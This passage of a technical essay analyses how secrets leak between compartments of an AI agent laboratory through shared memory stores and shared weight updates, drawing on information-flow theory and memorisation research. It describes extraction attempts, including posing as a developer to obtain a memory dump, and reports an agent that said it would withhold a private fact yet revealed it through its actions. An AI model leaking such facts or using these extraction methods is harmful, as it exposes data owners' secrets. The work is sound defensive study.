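With pooled training, every fragment can reach every instance in one night. In the chain, C gets A's fragment on the second night, through notes that instances in B wrote after reading A's notes. In general, a fragment can reach another compartment after *n* updates if a path of at most *n* arrows leads there from the fragment's original compartment. With the five-hour training cycle Cursor described, two updates would take ten hours.

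The chain carries information only from A through B to C, so an adversary in A learns nothing new from it but could learn all three fragments from the pooled training. An adversary in C could get all three either way. These flows are only possible ones, and the data-processing inequality limits how much they can carry. If B's notes contain only 300 bits of information about A's fragment, C can get at most 300 bits through them.

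Nobody in this example approved a transfer from A to C. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, argued that if a consistent policy lets information flow from A to B and from B to C, it must also let information flow from A to C. Goguen and Meseguer's definition, by contrast, allows a policy in which A may affect B and B may affect C, without assuming that A may affect C. Such a policy makes sense if someone in B reliably removes A's material before passing anything on. In an agent laboratory, the instances in B would often have to do this.

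Denning sorts information into classes. The running example has eight, one for each combination of fragments, from "none" to "A, B and C". Anything that depends on two pieces of information belongs to the class that covers both, and information may move only to places whose class includes everything in its own. A table built from A's and B's results belongs to the class "A and B", so instances with permission for A alone may not read it. Weights trained on all three compartments belong to the class "A, B and C", as does everything the model produces from then on, so an instance with permission for only one fragment could not use the model at all.

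FIDES, a security system for agents, labels an agent's context by combining the labels of everything the agent has read (*SPA*, 2026). A laboratory can replace that context with a clean one, but shared weights keep their label for as long as the laboratory uses them.

Denning also pointed out that information can flow when a program does nothing. If a program sets *b* to zero whenever *a* is zero, anyone who sees that *b* hasn't changed knows that *a* isn't zero. Similarly, suppose instances in B save a warning to a shared store whenever program code makes up more than 30% of the training data. On a day without a warning, a reader in A learns that code makes up 30% or less of the data. A filter that inspects every note would miss this flow because no note was written.

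### What a shared model has already read

Denning's rules work with the labels on information. Brewer and Nash's 1989 paper about financial firms, *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, described rules that depend on what a person has already read. A new analyst may open any client's files. Once she opens one oil company's files, she may still open a bank's, but never those of a competing oil company. The computer has to record everything she has opened, because a list of her current permissions wouldn't show what she knows. Brewer and Nash argued that the standard military model, which assigns clearances in advance, couldn't express this combination of free choice and strict rules. Sandhu later applied a lattice to the problem in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (1992).

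The policy also covers leaks through third parties. An analyst who reads an oil company's files could copy something into a bank's files, where a colleague who works for a competing oil company might see it. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid analysts to write to one client's files while they can read another client's confidential information. They make an exception for sanitised information, but assume that sanitising works. A shared memory store can pass information between clients in the same way as the bank's files.

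If the laboratory treats its three fragments as competing clients, each worker may read only one. Brewer and Nash prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are competing clients, so the laboratory needs at least three workers. With AI, it isn't obvious what counts as one worker. Brewer and Nash insist on counting people rather than programs, since otherwise an analyst could read both oil companies' files by opening each in a different program.

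The same reasoning applies to instances. If they start from frozen weights with no memory, nothing one instance reads can reach another, so each counts as a separate worker. But if the laboratory trains the shared weights on every instance's trajectories, the instances become like several programs that serve the same analyst. The model is then the only worker, and it has read all three fragments. To follow the policy, the laboratory would need at least three models that learn separately.

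A shared learning model is therefore a bit like an employee who has worked in every compartment, because revoking access to a repository doesn't remove what either of them learned there. But the comparison can mislead in other ways. A person who spent a month on the data mixture will remember the main idea, while a model might retain almost nothing usable from the same work. An employee can also notice strange questions and report them, whereas an adversary can rephrase a question for thousands of copies of a model, and one copy's refusal doesn't stop the others from answering. The laboratory can also reload last week's weights to get a model that never saw this week's work, which it can't do with an employee.

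### Clearing everyone for everything

One response is to accept that the shared model may contain information from all its users, and to clear every user for all of it. Security specialists call this "system high" operation. Under the US government definition, NIST's *system high mode*, everyone with access to a system has clearance and formal approval for all the information in it, even though each person needs only some of it. NIST's glossary lists the term for deletion, but the arrangement suits a shared learning model well. A company that trains one model on every team's work and protects it only from outsiders is in effect already operating this way.

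The laboratory in the example would then have to vet every engineer in A, B and C for the entire recipe. A contractor with clearance for the architecture alone could no longer use the model. Anything the model wrote, including code unrelated to training, would count as a possible copy of the recipe until someone reviewed it. A single bribed employee in A could give an adversary access to as many as 6,000 bits, instead of A's own 2,000 and about 130 from the summaries.

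The laboratory could limit system high to a small group with full clearance. That group would use the model that learns from all three compartments, while everyone else worked with frozen instances that keep no shared memory. The group could look for problems that span several compartments and send the others reviewed summaries of its conclusions. But the laboratory would have to keep the group's notes, trajectories and weights out of every later update to the frozen model.

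## Leakage through a shared memory store

The simplest way for B's fragment to reach A is through a *shared memory store*, a database or set of files that several instances write to and read from. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's memory into three stages. After a session, software writes information into the store. When a question arrives later, the software retrieves the most similar entries and adds them to the agent's context. The agent then responds based on that context.

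### From a note in B to an answer in A

Suppose an instance in B finishes a day of experiments and saves a note: "Validation loss on the small test model was lowest with 27.5% program code." (Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text from outside its training data.) The note is worth saving because the next instance in B will need the result. The software shortens the note to its key facts and indexes it with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of a few hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

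The next morning, an instance in A is comparing two designs and searches the store for ways to lower validation loss on the small test model. The software turns this query into a list of numbers *q* and compares it with the list *m* for each stored note, usually by cosine similarity:

sim(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

The top half multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom half corrects for the lengths of the lists, so the score is 1 when both point in exactly the same direction. The software returns the *k* notes with the highest scores. B's note is about the same measurement on the same test model, so it will probably be among them. The score does not depend on who wrote the note or who is asking.

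The instance in A now has part of B's fragment in its context. It chooses a vocabulary suited to program code and explains in its report that 27.5% of the training data will be code. Nobody attacked the system or broke a rule. The instance in B had permission to write to the store, the instance in A had permission to search it, and the search found a relevant note. A laboratory can prevent this by partitioning the store or labelling its entries, but a store works well as a memory without either.

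*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a very similar hypothetical case. An agent that serves a research group learns one scientist's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and writes them into a shared "playbook". A colleague later asks what the group is working on, and the agent's summary reveals the first scientist's unpublished research directions.

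Experiments suggest that the retrieval step often fails. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled 763 login records from the 99 users of AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the top five search results included another user's credentials. The rate ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes, and only partitioning the store by user brought it to zero. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a search by meaning returned entries off-limits to the requester in 43.9% of 164 tests. It also missed permitted entries in 4 of 28 tests.

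Agents don't necessarily act on what they retrieve. In So and colleagues' tests with ordinary notes, a DeepSeek model never used another person's login in 60 runs. But when the memory lacked the user's own login and presented one other person's login as the user's, seven models used it in 80% to 94% of runs. An instance in A is in a similar position, because it has no data mixture of its own to prefer over B's.

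The stronger adversary reads the whole context of A's instance, and so learns the secret as soon as the search returns it. The weaker adversary sees only the instance's answers, and can learn the secret only if the instance uses the note.

An answer can also reveal a note without quoting it. *AgentTell* (2026) studied agents that browse the web after learning a private fact. In 1,383 of 7,630 sessions, the agent wrote in its memory that it would not share the fact. It still gave the fact away in 784 of those sessions. In one case, Claude noted that it was continuing "without sharing this plan info with the new site" and then opened the help page for the user's own subscription plan. A's choice of words could similarly reveal something about B's data, even if the report never mentioned program code.

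### When one user's notes change another's results

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, measured how often an innocent session with one user spoils an agent's work for another. They wrote 34 requests, each with a convention that made sense only for the user making the request, such as "last year" meaning the past 12 months. They paired each request with up to three later tasks, which the agent (running GPT-4o) could do correctly without the earlier session. They ran each later task three times with the session in the shared memory.

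Two of their three datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU, contain hospital records. With these, the agent stored each earlier question with the code that answered it, and reused the code as an example. The third dataset simulated a Slack workspace in which the agent could see everyone's past conversations. Each convention changed what a term meant, how to process data (such as rounding costs to the nearest dollar), or the procedure (such as counting each patient only once).

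The table shows the percentage of later runs that the convention contaminated, first with the raw memory and then after an attempt to clean it.

| Type of convention | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a term | 59 → 28 | 89 → 63 | 83 → 0 |
| Data processing | 69 → 47 | 67 → 7 | 20 → 7 |
| Procedure | 44 → 41 | 64 → 50 | 67 → 7 |
| All types | 60 → 41 | 71 → 33 | 57 → 6 |

The overall rates with raw memory, 57% to 71%, show what tends to happen once the agent has found the note, not how common the problem would be in a large store. In the hospital tests, the memory held only five entries and the agent retrieved four of them, and Yang and colleagues deliberately made the earlier and later questions similar. Most of the resulting errors were hard to notice. On eICU, nearly all were confident wrong answers, with no crash or missing result to alert the user.

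A language model cleaned each record before the system stored it. The model removed personal preferences and local conventions, or stored nothing if it couldn't separate them from the rest. This worked well on conversations but much less well on records that contained code. In one case, a user asked for the size of a change in a patient's breathing rate, and the agent's code subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The cleaning model deleted the user's special request but left the code unchanged. When a later user asked for the ordinary change from first reading to last, the agent reused the code and answered 26 instead of −1.

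Research notes in B would often include code too. A cleaner could delete the sentence about 27.5% program code but leave the number 0.275 in a script that samples the training data. Better handling of code wouldn't fully solve the problem, because Yang and colleagues told their cleaner to keep facts and solution steps useful to other users, and B's data mixture is such a fact.

Yang and colleagues measured misapplied information, which is different from disclosure. If an instance in A read B's note and used it correctly, their test would find no contamination, although A would have learned a secret. A convention can also change the second user's answer without that user learning what the convention was. The experiment is still close to Goguen and Meseguer's test for noninterference, since it runs the same task with and without another user's session. Both shared memories clearly failed by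 that standard, but the rates don't measure how many bits of a secret a reader could recover.

### Relevant facts leak most

Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) measured disclosure in *PiSAs*, a benchmark of 265 workplace scenarios. The users cooperate, nobody attacks the system, and every task can be completed without revealing anything inappropriate. Each fact has one label for whether the task requires it and another for which users may know it. For example, a scheduling agent may need to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the employee has a medical appointment.

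The researchers gave each user an agent and told the agents firmly to protect privacy. The agents communicated either through a coordinator or directly with one another. With GPT-5.6 Sol and no memory, 11.0% of the facts that should have stayed hidden from a user reached that user's agent when the agents used a coordinator, and 13.4% did when they communicated directly. When the agents shared a memory store, the figures rose to 34.8% and 34.4%. With a private memory for each agent, they were 10.1% and 13.4%, so the increase came from sharing the memory.

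These figures include any fact that appeared, in at least one of three runs, in a store the wrong user's agent could read, even if the agent never opened that store. Some cases are also debatable, since human annotators agreed only 80.6% of the time with the benchmark's labels on who may know a fact. But these details can't explain a rise of more than 20 percentage points, because the same rules applied with and without shared memory.

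The shared store also had benefits. With a coordinator, agents sent 5.7 messages per run instead of 12.7, and gathered 66.4% of the facts they needed instead of 58.9%. Telling agents to be more careful reduced both the leaks and the benefits. In a smaller test in which agents had both private and shared memories, the strictest privacy instruction cut the exposure of hidden facts from 54.7% to 40.6%, but it also cut the share of necessary facts that agents gathered from 93.2% to 63.2%.

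Gupta and colleagues also measured how often a single agent included inappropriate facts when it gathered information for a task, and the rate depended heavily on the kind of fact. The agent included only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. Agents seem good at leaving out irrelevant personal facts and much worse at withholding something that might help. B's data mixture falls in the second group, because it would help A and the only reason to withhold it is a rule about who may know it.

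In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) reported much lower leak rates for personal facts. Their system, MIXUA, sorts each lesson into one of four memories, depending on whether it should be available to one user or all users, and to one agent or all agents. A planted private fact, such as a detail from a loan application, ended up in the wrong memory in at most 0.02% of tests. Users' preferences about document formats leaked more, at 0.9% to 4.8%.

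These results are encouraging for an office assistant but provide little evidence about how well MIXUA would protect research secrets. MIXUA is designed partly so that everyone can benefit from an insight that any agent discovers. Sharing also produced most of the performance gain. A single memory for everyone raised the agents' success rate by 11.5 percentage points, while memories limited to one user and one agent raised it by 4.3 points. B's finding contains no personal information and would help other agents, so MIXUA would probably put it in the memory that everyone can read. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can't express a secret that belongs to a team.

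Warning an agent that something is sensitive doesn't help much either. In Gupta and colleagues' tests on assigning work tickets, attaching a warning to each sensitive fact reduced violations only from 18.0% to 16.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Giving the agent a version of the fact without the private detail reduced them to 4.9%. The drawback, as with the approved summaries that pass between compartments, is that someone who knows the secret has to prepare each version in advance.

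### Usefulness, access control and forgetting

*GATEMEM* (2026) tests whether a shared memory can be useful, respect access rules and forget what people ask it to forget, all at the same time. Usefulness is included because a memory system could prevent every leak by refusing every request. The test consists of 91 long episodes in medical, office, educational and household settings, with an average of 13 people in each. Facts and permissions change during the episodes. At 2,218 checkpoints, someone asks the agent a question, sometimes in a deliberate attempt to get around the rules.

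Let U be the proportion of legitimate requests that the agent answers correctly, A the proportion of access tests it fails, and F the proportion of forgetting tests it fails. The overall score is

U × (1 − A) × (1 − F)

so a system can't make up for leaks by being helpful. The best result came from GPT-5.4 in the medical episodes, with the entire history in its context. It answered 91.4% of legitimate requests, failed 10.4% of the access tests and failed 2.3% of the forgetting tests, for a score of 0.914 × 0.896 × 0.977, or about 80%.

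Offices are more like a laboratory, and the same model did worse there. It answered 89.6% of legitimate requests but failed 33.9% of access tests. When the system instead searched the history and took the access policy into account, access failures fell to 19.9%, but the share of legitimate requests answered also fell, to 76.0%. The overall score rose only from 56.5% to 57.0%. In the medical episodes, adding the policy to an ordinary search reduced access failures from 25.0% to 10.9%, but also correct answers from 64.8% to 37.1%.

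No combination of model and memory system did well on everything. The more capable models usually scored higher, so newer ones may well leak less. Some of the access failures were harmless, because *GATEMEM* counts any answer as a failure if the agent should have refused, even when the answer reveals nothing. But some agents revealed secrets while appearing to withhold them. When a patient's relative asked which of two medical charts an entry belonged to, one system marked its answer as redacted but named the chart anyway. Software that only checked whether the agent had restricted its answer would have missed this leak.

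### Whether a summary removes the secret

Many memory systems store summaries instead of complete records, which might remove secrets. Chen and colleagues tested this with random strings. They took 500 sets of past conversations from LongMemEval, a benchmark for long-term memory, and hid three sentences in each, such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829". There are about 5.6 billion possible strings of this form (about 32 bits), so a model almost certainly couldn't guess one.

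They then tried to extract the strings by asking for them directly, by asking what the agent remembered about the user, and by posing as a developer who wanted a memory dump. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent repeated the string exactly. They also measured useful recall, the proportion of ordinary questions about the conversations that the agent answered correctly. In the table, the first number is the extraction rate and the second is useful recall.

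| What the system stored | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's full messages | 0.73 / 0.57 | 0.70 / 0.59 | 0.68 / 0.63 |
| Key facts | 0.29 / 0.52 | 0.28 / 0.54 | 0.24 / 0.51 |
| One sentence per session | 0.27 / 0.50 | 0.02 / 0.52 | 0.08 / 0.48 |

The Llama results come from only 100 sets of conversations. On all three models, storing key facts prevented well over half of the extractions and reduced useful recall by much less. When full messages were stored, retrieving more entries helped both the user and the attacker. On Gemma, retrieving six entries instead of one raised useful recall from 0.46 to 0.66 and extraction from 0.47 to about 0.90. When key facts were stored, retrieving more entries made almost no difference on LongMemEval, but on a second benchmark with longer histories it raised the extraction rate from 0.20 to 0.34.

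GPT-4o-mini always refused the fake developer, but this offered little protection because the model often answered when the researchers asked for the string directly. The weaker adversary could also ask for it directly.

B's fragment of 2,000 bits is equivalent to about 62 of these strings. If each survived at Gemma's rate for key facts, the adversary could extract about 18 of them, or nearly 600 bits. This is probably an underestimate for a research insight, because a good summary should leave out a random token that has no bearing on the rest of the conversation but keep "27.5% program code gave the lowest loss", which is the main result of B's session.

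Another of Chen and colleagues' measurements supports this. They divided the facts needed for correct answers into those an agent could paraphrase and those it had to reproduce exactly, such as names or numbers. On Gemma, summarising hardly changed recall of the facts that could be paraphrased, which went from 0.44 to 0.43. Recall of exact facts fell from 0.40 with full messages to 0.37 with key facts and 0.32 with one sentence per session. Storing key facts therefore reduced recall of useful exact facts by about 8%, but removed 60% of the random strings. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but a detail's survival appears to depend more on its usefulness than on its precision.

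None of these experiments planted a real research result. A short summary would lose some of B's 100 settings but would tend to keep the most important ones. Five settings of 20 bits each make up only 5% of the fragment, yet they could save a competitor from running the most expensive experiments. Summaries also accumulate, so if each session in B dealt with four different settings and its summary kept all four, 25 summaries would contain the entire fragment.

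### Deleting a note and its copies

If the laboratory deletes B's note from the shared store, its contents may survive in summaries. In a test on 50 sets of conversations, Chen and colleagues deleted the original messages containing the random strings but kept the summaries. With key-fact summaries, the strings remained recoverable in 21% of cases on Gemma and 22% on GPT-4o-mini. On Gemma, the rate was the same without deletion, because the agent had been reading the summaries all along.

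Three other methods reduced the rate to zero: writing new summaries from the cleaned messages, deleting the string from every copy, and replacing it everywhere with a redaction mark. But all three are easier with a random string, which looks the same in every copy. If one summary contains "27.5% program code" and another contains "slightly more than a quarter of the data should be code", a search for the first phrase will miss the second. Chen and colleagues' test, which checks only for exact matches, would miss it too.

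Copies can also survive in places that the agent never searches. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a trial in which mem0, a popular memory system for agents, turned six messages containing three secrets into 11 memories. Searching for the secrets and deleting every match removed three memories, and none of the remaining ones mentioned a secret. But all three secrets were still on the disk, in the database of past changes and in the file behind the search index. The weaker adversary would not find them there, but a hacker with access to the server might.

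A stricter rule would delete everything that the system derived from the secret. In the mem0 trial, this would have left only one of the 11 memories, because mem0 looks at the last ten messages whenever it writes a new memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar losses for LinEra, which records which messages each memory came from. Forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the memories when they summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when each covered only four messages. A laboratory that expects to delete things should therefore have each summary cover only a few messages, although this makes the summaries less useful for finding patterns across many sessions.

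Deleting every copy of a secret can still leave enough evidence to work it out. *MemCut* (2026) tested what a reader could recover from the related entries that remained after a deletion. In 12 of 16 configurations, the easiest facts to recover were those that followed from a chain of relationships, such as a person's link to a firm through someone else. The entries in such a chain often share few words with the deletion request, so a similarity search can overlook them.

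In the example, the instance in A may have saved its own note recommending a larger vocabulary because of all the program code. That note is in A's part of the store, under A's name, and doesn't explicitly mention B. The laboratory would have to know that the instance had read B's note, and then decide whether to delete the new note even though it is good architecture research. The trajectory of the session in A also contains B's note word for word, because the search returned it as a tool result. If the laboratory has since trained a model on that trajectory, cleaning the store won't remove what the model learned from it.

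## What a weight update retains from each compartment

Once a laboratory has trained the shared weights on notes or trajectories from compartment B, B's secret may persist as tiny changes to billions of weights, which every instance in compartment A also runs on.

### One training step

Training software works through text in batches, often of 32 to 1,024 examples. For each example, it measures how badly the model predicted the text (the loss) and calculates a *gradient*. This is a list with one number per weight, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The software then averages the gradients and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, write the step as

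θ_new = θ_old − η × (1/m) × Σ ∇L(xⱼ)

where θ stands for the weights, η is a small number called the learning rate, m is the number of examples in the batch, and ∇L(xⱼ) is the gradient for example j.

Suppose one weight is 0.500, the learning rate is 0.01, and the batch contains one example from each compartment. For this weight, A's example has a gradient of 3, B's has −1 and C's has 1. The average is 1, so the new weight is 0.490. Three gradients of 1 would also have given 0.490. The software saves only the result, so nobody can label B's share of it the way they could label a note in a database.

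The laboratory can keep a list of the notes in each batch, but it can't use the list to subtract B's influence later, because every gradient after this step depends on weights that B's example changed. B therefore also affects what the model learns from A and C.

A step on B's text does not change all of A's answers equally. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a formula, based on work by Ren and Sutherland, for how training on one text x changes the model's predictions for another text x′:

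Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

G describes the model's error on the training text, and A converts the result into a change in the log-probability of each possible next word. K, the important term for compartments, measures how similar the model's gradients are for the two texts, or roughly how much the predictions for both depend on the same weights. If K is zero, training on x leaves the predictions for x′ unchanged, to a first approximation.

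B's note covers validation loss and program code. Instances in A measure validation loss on the same small test model, so their questions are among those the note is most likely to affect. A question about holiday rotas would probably have little in common with the note.

### Exposure

Carlini and colleagues also devised a way to measure whether a model has memorised a particular string. They plant a random string, called a canary, in the training data. After training, they list all the strings that they might have planted and rank them by the probability the model gives each one. The canary's *exposure* is

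exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank)

To apply this to B's note, the laboratory could take the sentence "Validation loss on the small test model was lowest with __% program code" and fill the gap with each of the 1,000 values from 0.0 to 99.9. If the true value, 27.5, ranks fourth, its exposure is 9.97 − 2, or about 8 bits. An adversary who tried the candidates in order would need four guesses, compared with about 500 on average without the model. A value ranked first would have the highest possible exposure, 9.97 bits. Strings that nobody planted have a median exposure of 1 bit.

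The calculation assumes that the secret is random, but 27.5% is not. A model that never saw B's work might rank it highly because it is a sensible share of code. The laboratory would therefore have to compare exposure before and after the update.

A model can also have memorised a string without being likely to produce it. Carlini and colleagues planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a model's training data and found that the model ranked it first out of a billion possibilities, an exposure of about 30 bits. It was roughly 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by one digit. Yet the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a user who let the model complete the sentence would have got a wrong number. An adversary who can see the model's probabilities can instead search for the most probable complete string. The stronger adversary in A may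 be able to do this if the software running the model returns those probabilities, but the weaker one sees only answers and can't do it directly.

In these experiments, one small model memorised a social security number even though the researchers stopped training before it began to overfit. The model had about 600,000 weights and was trained on five megabytes of financial news, to which the researchers had added a single sentence containing the number. When given the first few digits, the model completed the rest.

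However, the amount of other data matters. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails, learned from billions of word sequences. A canary that appeared once in that data left no measurable trace, and one that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of just 10 bits. B's notes would probably be safer as a tiny part of a huge training set than in a nightly update on a few thousand trajectories.

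### Room for the recipe

Exposure measures memorisation one string at a time. To measure how much a model can memorise in total, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models, some of them on random strings (*How much do language models memorize?*). Random strings have no pattern to learn, so if a model predicts its training strings better than chance, it must have stored information about them. The team added up how many fewer bits each string took to encode with the model's predictions than without them. As they used more strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

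At 3.6 bits per weight, B's 2,000-bit fragment needs the capacity of about 560 weights, and the entire recipe needs about 1,700. A model with a trillion weights could store about 600 million such recipes.

Later estimates don't change this conclusion. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight from earlier research. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured 3.95 bits per weight when they trained all of a small model's weights, and 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight for LoRA adapters, the most popular kind. The lowest figure, 0.78 to 0.83 bits, comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), in which models memorised random labels instead of strings. Even at that rate, about 2,600 weights would be enough to store B's fragment.

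These rates also estimate an adapter's capacity better than its file size does. A 10-megabyte adapter with 16-bit weights has about 5 million weights. At 2 bits each, they could store 10 million bits, which is an eighth of the file's size and enough to hold the recipe about 1,700 times.

But a model may have room for a fragment without learning it. Researchers measure capacity by training a model on the same strings repeatedly until it stores hardly anything more. In ordinary training, a model may see a passage only once, among many others that change the weights in different ways. Morris and colleagues found that as real text exceeds a model's capacity, the model stores less about individual examples and learns more general patterns. They predict that for most modern language models, nobody can reliably tell whether an average passage was in the training data.

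Tan and colleagues directly tested the difference between capacity and learning. They trained an adapter with 2.2 million weights, enough to store several million bits, on questions about invented staff records. They hid 36 random eight-digit numbers among the answers it had to produce. Each number is worth 26.4 bits, so all 36 amount to less than 1,000 bits. Training went through the data three times, so a count of one in the table's first column means that number came up three times in training. The last column applies the same proportions to B's fragment.

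| Appearances in the training data | Bits stored, out of 26.4 | Same share of B's 2,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | about 340 |
| 4 | 18.9 | about 1,430 |
| 16 | 23.8 | about 1,800 |

B's settings aren't eight-digit numbers like the secrets in this experiment, and a large model might learn faster than the half-billion-weight model tested. Still, the results suggest that repetition matters much more than available space. The training method also matters. When Tan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, the adapter stored none of the secrets because the model almost never guessed the right number and so received no reward.

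### Copying is not memorising

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Unmasking the Secret Code* that repetition doesn't always lead to memorisation. In experiments at OpenAI, they trained GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 20 billion weights, to classify questions from bank customers, and added 64 canaries to the training data. Each canary paired a customer's name with a four-digit code, which the model always had to include in its answer. In one version of the training data, the question also contained the code. In the other, they replaced the code in the question with "[redacted]".

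They then tested both models with the code hidden. With 10,000 possible codes, the highest exposure is 13.29 bits. The model trained to produce codes it couldn't see reached this maximum in the median case after at most 16 appearances of each canary. The model that could see the codes during training stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 appearances. It had learned to copy, and when the researchers put a different code in the question, it copied that one instead.

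Agents' trajectories probably contain both situations. Suppose an instance in B opens a configuration file that contains the number 0.275 and repeats it in a script. If the laboratory trains a model to write that script with the file still in view, the model can learn to copy the number without memorising it. But when an instance reports a value it has worked out from 40 experiments, the number may not appear earlier in the text. In the OpenAI experiments, when the question contained a code only in an encoded form, such as binary, models usually memorised it more than a visible code and less than a redacted one. Memorisation of a result that the model could calculate from the experiments in view might also fall in between.

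When a laboratory cleans its training data, incomplete redaction could be worse than none. If a filter removes 0.275 from the configuration file but misses it in the script, the model can no longer copy the number from there and has to memorise it.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the same canary can look safe or badly exposed depending on the rest of the training run. At a constant learning rate, canaries that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.68 bits if they came in the first fifth of training and 13.29 bits if they came in the last fifth. When the learning rate fell towards zero, the early canaries were more exposed than the late ones, which reached only 1.32 bits. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 bits when every canary appeared four times, but reached the maximum when others in the same data appeared more often.

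A laboratory could plant canaries in B's notes to check each update, but a low reading would be weak evidence that real secrets are safe. Ordinary quality tests wouldn't reveal the problem either. Training raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the banking task from 56% to over 91%, whether or not the data contained canaries.

### Reciting a fact and using it

Unlike a four-digit code, which is either right or wrong, a research finding is valuable because someone can act on it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion weights on invented facts, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." One training method repeated the bare statement in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and situations showing the fact's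 consequences.

The models then answered new questions without the fact in view. Some questions asked for the fact itself, and others required the model to use it, such as working out whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. (It would melt, because liquid nitrogen is very cold.) Strict grading counted only the correct conclusion, while lenient grading also gave credit for stating the relevant fact without answering the question.

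After training on bare statements, models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading. They could often recite the fact but not use it. Training eight times as long on the same sentence didn't help. When models trained on varied examples instead, the gap was only 3 to 4 points.

Some of those examples showed how to apply the fact, which might have made the test too easy. O'Neill and colleagues therefore ran a version with 24 different recall questions and restatements but no worked applications. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Training on many different forms of the same fact was enough for the model to draw conclusions that the training data never contained.

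The researchers also trained the 4-billion-weight model on 20 facts in sequence and then tested it on the first 19. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when trained only on bare statements and 46% when trained only on varied examples. On a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

In a further experiment, the model learned ten later facts after each of 24 original ones. How well it retained the original fact depended on how it was trained on the later facts, not on whether it had learned the original from varied examples. The table shows accuracy on the original fact after the ten later ones.

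| Training on the original fact | Later facts as bare statements | Later facts with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether a secret from B stays usable may therefore depend less on B's notes than on what the laboratory trains on in the following weeks. The cause is not entirely clear. Repeating one sentence moved the weights further than training on varied examples for the same number of steps, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. Keeping the weight changes for successive facts in more separate directions, a remedy some researchers have proposed, had no clear effect on accuracy.

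Forgetting also provides poor protection. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which the model had learned a bare statement and could no longer answer any question about it correctly. In the median case, the statement kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. Most of the model's wrong answers contained a fact from later in the sequence, as if newer facts had replaced the older ones as answers. An adversary with a better way of asking might still extract the older facts.

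But the experiment didn't show that anyone could recover them. Some of the remaining increase may come from the statement's general wording rather than its key detail. If a model assigned a higher probability to every sentence about Zorvathine's melting point, including false ones, the true temperature would score higher without standing out from the others. To check for this, researchers would have to rank the true value against alternatives, as the exposure test does.

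### Why research notes are risky training data

An active research team produces material much like O'Neill and colleagues' varied examples. When instances in B find that 27.5% program code works best, one saves a note, another writes a weekly summary, a third explains the choice in a code comment, and a fourth compares it with a failed experiment. A dreaming process may then rewrite all of this as a wiki page. Each piece states the finding in different words, and several draw conclusions from it. A model trained on this material might apply the finding when an instance in A asks how large a vocabulary to use, as well as complete B's original sentence.

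Removing duplicates from the training data is a standard way to reduce memorisation, and it would help if B's logs contained the same note 50 times. But a filter for identical passages would miss rewordings, which do more than exact copies to make a fact usable. To remove those, the laboratory would have to find passages with the same meaning and decide how many to keep. That would also remove much of what makes the update useful, since the findings that agents mention most often are usually the ones the laboratory wants its other agents to learn.

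B's most important results are likely to be the most repeated and the most varied, while a setting mentioned once in a log may leave almost no trace. The average number of bits a model stores per note could therefore look reassuringly small even if the model had learned the five most important settings.

Shared notes still carry facts more reliably than weights do. The original Qwen3 model answered 91% of the questions correctly under lenient grading when the fact was in its prompt. An earlier version of the study, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), tracked some facts through up to 100 later updates and concluded that context is the reliable channel when facts have to survive. A laboratory that cares more about how often secrets leak than about how hard they are to remove should address its shared store first.

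The experiment may, however, understate how much a well-designed update can retain. Training on 20 facts one after another lowered the model's score on a set of general questions from 81.0% to 62.3%, even with varied examples. No laboratory would release an update that did this much damage, but a method that avoided the damage might also retain more of the facts.

### Getting a fragment back out

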